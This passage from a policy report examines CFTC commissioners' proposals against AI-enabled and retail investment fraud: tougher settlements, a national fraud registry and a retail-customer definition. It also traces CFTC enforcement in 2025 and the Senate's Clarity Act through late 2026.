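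Victims sometimes have a chance of getting money back. In March 2025 a court ordered the recovery of nearly $2.3 million for people who had lost money in an online romance scam that used a fake trading platform. In such cases, tracing and freezing assets quickly helps victims more than a larger fine does.

### Admissions, repeat offenders and retail victims

Goldsmith Romero had more developed views on enforcement in general, and they had little to do with AI. Regulators commonly let defendants settle without admitting that they did anything wrong. In September 2022 she proposed that the CFTC consider demanding admissions if a case involved at least one of several factors:

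- egregious conduct or a criminal scheme
- significant harm, or a risk of it, to customers or markets
- a repeat offender
- obstruction, lying or concealment in an investigation
- a need to send a strong message about a particular practice

She named this the Heightened Enforcement Accountability and Transparency (HEAT) test. A year later she applied it to Squared Financial, a broker that had let retail customers and others trade gold, silver and foreign currency on an unregistered platform. Customers had lost nearly $2.7 million, and under the settlement the broker would pay a $170,000 penalty without admitting anything. In *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*, Goldsmith Romero (2023) supported bringing the case but not the settlement, which she said was too weak a deterrent. She objected to how the CFTC was using its existing powers and wanted it to use "all of our enforcement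 tools" to protect retail customers.

In a press release about her departure, which was likely to be generous, the CFTC credited her with ending its routine practice of settling every case without an admission, and noted that she had called for stricter penalties for repeat offenders. A Senate bill, S. 2920, would write a similar idea into law for the SEC. According to the advocacy site Modern Action, it would allow penalties of up to triple the usual maximum for people with a securities fraud conviction, or an SEC judgment or order in a fraud case, in the previous five years.

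These ideas work best against businesses with something to lose. A broker may fear admitting wrongdoing more than paying a fine, since customers and other regulators will read the admission. A gang running a fake trading site has no reputation to protect and is unlikely to negotiate a settlement. Punishing repeat offenders also requires identifying them, and criminals can now use AI to generate a new face and new identity documents for each scam.

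The Squared Financial case suggests one way her approach could apply to AI-enabled fraud. Goldsmith Romero blamed the broker, which had not run the losing investment pool itself, for failing to check the company and adviser behind it. They were unregistered, had a history of violations and were still promoting the pool on YouTube as profitable after losing most of its money. She also criticized the broker's customer identity and anti-money-laundering checks. The CFTC could similarly pursue registered firms that handle scammers' money after inadequate checks, though it would have to allow for forgeries good enough to deceive a careful firm.

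### Kristin Johnson's proposals and the staff advisory

Kristin Johnson, another CFTC commissioner, made more specific proposals about AI fraud. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets*, Johnson (2024) called for an AI fraud task force and a "formal policy" of heavier penalties for people who use AI to lure vulnerable investors. She mentioned "deepfake investment schemes". She also wanted more information on how firms use AI and a joint task force with other regulators.

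The CFTC could do parts of this without a new law, because it can create a task force and ask courts for larger penalties within the existing limits. Johnson said that higher penalties "will stymie the proliferation of misconduct", but she gave no evidence for it. Courts already impose penalties of triple the gain in some large fraud cases, so there may be little room to go higher unless Congress raises the limits.

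It is also hard to define which frauds should carry an extra penalty for using AI. As examples of the threat, Johnson cited the CFTC's January 2024 advisory on trading bots and a foreign currency fund whose operators had allegedly misrepresented their use of AI. Both concern AI as a selling point. A penalty for using AI would miss a promoter who only pretends to have a bot, but it would cover a scammer who uses a chatbot to fix his grammar. As more criminals use chatbots this way, the extra penalty would come to apply to almost any fraud. A narrower rule about impersonating people would avoid most of these problems.

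Johnson was commenting on an advisory that CFTC staff issued the same day, 5 December 2024, and the advisory takes the opposite approach. Staff reminded exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms that their obligations are "technology neutral" and apply however sophisticated the technology is. Staff also said firms should assess the risks of using AI and update their procedures and controls as appropriate. In *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at GAIM Ops AI Summit*, Johnson (2025) quoted this instruction but added that the CFTC itself should take "an active role" in understanding the risks.

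The technology-neutral position is largely right for deepfake fraud, because lying to people about a bitcoin fund is illegal whether the scammer uses a hired actor or an AI-generated one. The position is weaker for the trading programs that worried Wellman, because a rule that depends on intent applies differently to a human manipulator and a program, even if it never mentions technology. The advisory was for firms under CFTC oversight, so it could not do much about anonymous scammers.

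### CFTC enforcement since 2025

The CFTC did not adopt Johnson's task force idea. In February 2025, acting chairman Caroline Pham merged the enforcement division's nine specialized task forces into two, one for complex fraud and one for retail fraud and general enforcement. By May the division had closed or otherwise dealt with about half of its open matters, several hundred in all. Paul Weiss quotes Pham as saying this would free staff for "catching fraudsters and scammers and helping victims".

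Payne and Newman (2025), in *How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next*, counted 10 new enforcement actions in 2025, down from 56 in 2024. Six of the 10 came from a push to clear minor compliance matters, so at most four concerned fraud. None of the 10 concerned digital assets, although many AI scams involve crypto. Pham's change of priorities did not produce more cases in its first year, but it might later, because fraud investigations can take years.

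Within months of Goldsmith Romero's departure, the CFTC partly moved away from her policy on admissions. Some of its compliance settlements over employees' use of unapproved messaging apps no longer included the admissions it had demanded in earlier, similar cases.

The CFTC also had fewer people to bring cases after it cut its staff by roughly 20 percent in 2025, according to PLANADVISER, a financial trade publication. In May, a federal court also threw out its case against Traders Global and sanctioned the agency for "willful and bad faith conduct". In October, another court initially refused to approve proposed orders against two people accused of crypto fraud because the agency had not sufficiently justified the orders.

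Johnson left in September 2025, which made Pham the only commissioner. Michael Selig replaced Pham in December and was still the only commissioner in April 2026, when he told lawmakers he was prepared to finalize rules by himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Chairman Set to Adopt Rules Solo as Panel Vacancies Persist* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Likely Road Ahead for the CFTC Under Chair Selig* (2025) explains that he can do so because the Commodity Exchange Act sets no minimum number of commissioners for a decision. Selig could therefore quickly adopt Johnson's penalty policy if he agreed with it. But no other commissioner is there to object publicly to a weak settlement, as Goldsmith Romero did in the Squared Financial case.

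Neither law firm's account of 2025 includes a CFTC case against someone for using a deepfake. The closest match is the judgment over the automated trading program, which concerned an AI-themed scam. The SEC's suit over AI trading signals that never existed is the same kind of case.

The Commodity Exchange Act lets a state's attorney general or securities regulator sue over most violations on behalf of the state's residents, even when the CFTC does not. In one joint case, the CFTC and 30 state regulators sued a company and a man, both of whom they could name, over precious metals sold to older people at inflated prices. In 2025, a court ordered the defendants to pay $25.6 million in restitution and a penalty of the same size.

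## Her proposals for a fraud registry and a legal definition of retail customer

Goldsmith Romero also proposed a public registry of financial fraudsters and a legal category for ordinary customers. She hoped these would protect people before they paid, since penalties usually come after the money is gone. Both proposals concerned fraud and retail trading in general, not AI.

### The National Financial Fraud Registry

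Goldsmith Romero first proposed the registry in December 2019, while she was inspector general for the bank bailout. At the same time, her office published a searchable online database of its own cases, with nearly 400 convictions, guilty pleas and fines from the previous decade, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SIGTARP Calls for a National Financial Fraud Registry*. She seems to have intended the registry for investigators as much as the public, since she complained of "no easy access to information when trying to determine where to investigate".

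In September 2023 Goldsmith Romero proposed the national fraud registry again, this time to state securities regulators. Each federal agency would enter its fraud convictions, sentences, civil fines and other resolved enforcement actions on a single public site. State and local agencies could join, or states could set up their own registries. Her office had left unresolved cases out of its database to protect defendants' right to due process, and the national registry would also leave them out.

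She argued that the registry would let people check someone before trusting them with money, deter fraudsters, and help the government identify repeat offenders. She told Chris Prentice of Reuters that crypto had brought her back to the idea because fraud was "massively present" there and information about it was disjointed.

The deterrence argument is the weakest of the three. Her office's database had existed for almost four years by then, but she gave no example of anyone it had deterred. A registry might also encourage some offenders to work under false names, which AI has made easier.

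The clearest objections on record are practical, and she raised them herself. She told Prentice that finding one agency to host the registry and securing the initial funding would be a challenge. She also admitted to the state regulators that the registry would take substantial cooperation.

A registry of "resolved enforcement actions" would presumably include settlements, and many defendants settle without admitting wrongdoing. Visitors might take these entries as proof of guilt, and firms might fight small cases harder to stay off a public list of fraudsters.

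### Background checks that people can already do

The best-known tool is BrokerCheck, where FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, publishes stockbrokers' work histories and disciplinary records. In her November 2023 speech to the Consumer Federation of America, *Financial Stability is Foundational for Consumer Protection*, Goldsmith Romero (2023) called such databases insufficient because most fraudsters are not brokers registered with FINRA.

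The National Futures Association offers a similar service for the derivatives industry, BASIC, where anyone can look up whether a firm or person is registered with the CFTC and whether regulators have disciplined them. The CFTC also publishes the Registration Deficient (RED) List of foreign firms that appear to be dealing with Americans without the required registration. It can add a firm before any court has ruled against it, so the list can warn people earlier than her registry could. But fraudsters can abandon a listed name and open a new website under another.

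The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, came closer to her idea in December 2022, when it proposed a public registry of nonbank financial companies under agency or court orders. Like her, it wanted to track repeat offenders, but her registry would also have covered individuals and criminal convictions.

When she revived her proposal, no national database let people search across federal agencies and states, as Prentice reported. Goldsmith Romero wanted to fill that gap, which matters because someone convicted of mortgage fraud who moves into crypto may never have needed a license from either FINRA or the CFTC.

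### Three sellers and what a search would find

Suppose a careful customer looks up the seller before investing. The result depends heavily on what kind of criminal the seller is.

| Seller | BASIC or BrokerCheck | Proposed registry |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted mortgage fraudster selling a crypto fund under his own name | Probably no record | His conviction |
| First-time promoter of a fake AI trading bot | Probably no record | Nothing |
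| Criminal abroad using a deepfake of an honest adviser | The adviser's genuine record | Nothing |

The registry would be most useful against convicted fraudsters, but only if people search it. In the Squared Financial case, Goldsmith Romero noted that the broker failed to follow its own policy of obtaining proof of registration. It also let the investment pool use a middleman with a history of foreign currency violations that the broker knew or should have known about. If a professional firm skips the check, many customers will too. The registry would also need ages, photographs or some other way to distinguish people with the same name. Otherwise it could harm honest people and let fraudsters claim mistaken identity.

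The bot promoter has no record to find, and even after regulators take action against him, it could be years before he appears in the registry. The judgment against Steynberg came about two years after his Mirror Trading pool ended, and the one against the binary options companies came about six years after the CFTC sued. Listing pending cases would warn people sooner but would give up the due process that Goldsmith Romero wanted to protect.

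BASIC may do better here, because a missing registration can be a warning sign. Someone who pools customers' money to trade futures or foreign currency generally has to register with the CFTC. The warning is weaker in crypto, since an honest business that only buys and sells bitcoin doesn't need to register with the CFTC.

When a criminal impersonates an honest adviser, as happened with Raymond James advisers, looking up the adviser can make the scam more convincing. A national registry would add another reassuring result, but no database can confirm that the person on the video call is the adviser. To confirm this, the customer has to call back on a number found independently, as the FBI recommends.

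Goldsmith Romero had good reason to doubt that people would read a warning in the registry that a clean record proves nothing, even if it appeared beside every empty result.

### A separate category for ordinary customers

In the same speech to state regulators, Goldsmith Romero said that people who trade through apps receive the disclosures on their phones, scroll down without reading or understanding them, and click "accept". Courts uphold these agreements. She therefore wanted regulators to consider how firms deliver disclosures as well as what the disclosures contain, and suggested that states might be better placed than the federal government to act on this.

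Two months later she recommended plain-English disclosures as a possible protection for retail customers. Simpler wording doesn't help someone who never reads it, so the two ideas depend on each other. She did not go into this much detail, but a short warning at the moment of payment would probably help more than a clear document at sign-up.

The law has to define ordinary customers before it can give them their own protections. The SEC had rules to protect retail investors when Goldsmith Romero worked there, but the CFTC had nothing equivalent. The Commodity Exchange Act identifies "eligible contract participants", who are mostly institutions and very wealthy people, and puts everyone else in one leftover group, including a nurse with $500 in a trading app. At Brookings, Goldsmith Romero called this "weird" and said the group could include a person with $10 million or a hedge fund with up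 to $5 million.

Goldsmith Romero had been proposing a separate retail category since 2022. Some protections would still apply to everyone in the current group, but the CFTC could add others for regular households without imposing them on professionals. She did not say how to distinguish the two and asked consumer groups to suggest a test.

Wealth alone would be a poor test of who needs protection. A retired couple who have just sold a house may have a lot of money and no trading experience, which would make them attractive targets for relationship investment scams. If the definition of retail customer left out "high net worth" customers, as Goldsmith Romero suggested, it could exclude some of the people with the most to lose.

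There seems to have been little open opposition. According to Goldsmith Romero, when Senator Debbie Stabenow asked the CFTC's chairman at a hearing, he agreed that the agency needed a definition of retail customer. Aaron Klein, who moderated the Brookings talk, came closest to identifying a drawback. He observed that retail investors get more protection and disclosure but also a narrower choice of investments, to keep them from losing their life savings. Some small traders would resent that limit, and Goldsmith Romero said that new protections should go together with financial inclusion.

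In November 2023 she had described the new category as something the CFTC would create, but by May 2025 she said the agency could not do so without Congress. When Klein asked what she would have done differently, she first said she wished she had spent more time on Capitol Hill so that the crypto bill then in progress would include a definition. Klein suggested that someone in Congress propose an amendment, and she replied, "Put it on, please. It needs to happen."

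### Which frauds these protections could reach

A retail category creates duties for firms that obey the law. It would help a customer whose registered broker hides its fees or uses a chatbot that invents a history of steady profits. It would do little to stop the operator of a fake trading site, who won't register and can copy a plain-English risk disclosure from a real exchange to make the site look more respectable.

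Protections for retail customers could still reach some of these scams indirectly. Victims of relationship investment scams often buy cryptocurrency from a legitimate business before sending it to the criminals. A rule could require that business to warn a retail customer, or to wait a day, before the customer's first large transfer to an unfamiliar address. This protection would not depend on how convincing the deepfake was. But the delay would annoy honest customers, and a victim who trusts the scammer may ignore the warning.

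Goldsmith Romero did not propose a rule of this kind. It would be a better use of her proposed retail customer definition against AI-enabled fraud than another disclosure requirement.

### The Clarity Act and the position in late 2026

The bill she had hoped to influence became the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would divide crypto regulation between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share. The House passed a version in 2025. In July 2026, Senate Republicans released their own version, which merged the work of two committees.

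The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) summarizes several provisions for retail customers. Crypto exchanges would have to give them "risk-appropriate disclosures", and the CFTC would get an Office of the Digital Commodity Retail Advocate. Crypto firms would have to publish material on how to spot and report fraud. The SEC and CFTC would also study how well retail customers understand digital assets and which ways of informing them work. Goldsmith Romero had asked regulators to consider something close to this study.

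The summary, however, does not mention a definition of "retail customer". The definitions at the start of the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, do not include one either, though they apply to the half that came from the Banking Committee. The CFTC half grew out of the Agriculture Committee's *Digital Commodity Intermediaries Act* (2026). In February, that committee defined crypto brokers and dealers largely by whether they serve "a person who is not an eligible contract participant". Goldsmith Romero had criticized this same leftover category.

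The bill also does not change existing rules for futures and swaps. Its retail disclosures would therefore apply to people buying coins, but she originally proposed the definition because more small traders were entering crypto derivatives markets.

Other parts of the bill could do more against scams. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026), people who run crypto trading pools or give trading advice for pay would have to register with the CFTC, subject to exemptions. This might well cover sellers of AI trading signals, in which case a missing registration would be a useful warning sign in crypto too. The bill would also limit new customers' transactions at crypto ATMs and protect firms from private lawsuits if they briefly hold a suspicious transfer in good faith. These holds would be voluntary, but they could stop a payment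 even when the victim still believes it is legitimate.

The advocacy group Consumer Reports (2026) told the Agriculture Committee in January that the committee's bill made progress but left consumer risks unresolved. Opponents of the merged bill considered it too lenient on the industry and objected to giving most of the work to a much smaller regulator, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

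On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on a motion to advance the bill toward debate, as EconoTimes reported in *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought it unlikely to pass in time. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Daodu cites reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill based on Representative Maxine Waters' "crypto investor bill of rights". A retail definition would fit into such a bill, but it isn't clear that anyone plans to include one.

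Even with a legal definition of retail customer, the CFTC would have to write many of the protections, and it had only one commissioner for much of 2026. At Brookings, Goldsmith Romero worried about the agency gaining new crypto powers with a single decision-maker, because no colleague could argue for stronger customer protections. The bill's sponsors included a nonbinding statement that the commission should have all its members before the new rules take effect.

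The registry has made less progress than the definition. No federal agency appears to have adopted the registry, and the sponsors' list of new tools against crypto crime includes grants, training and a task force on fraud but no public record of offenders.
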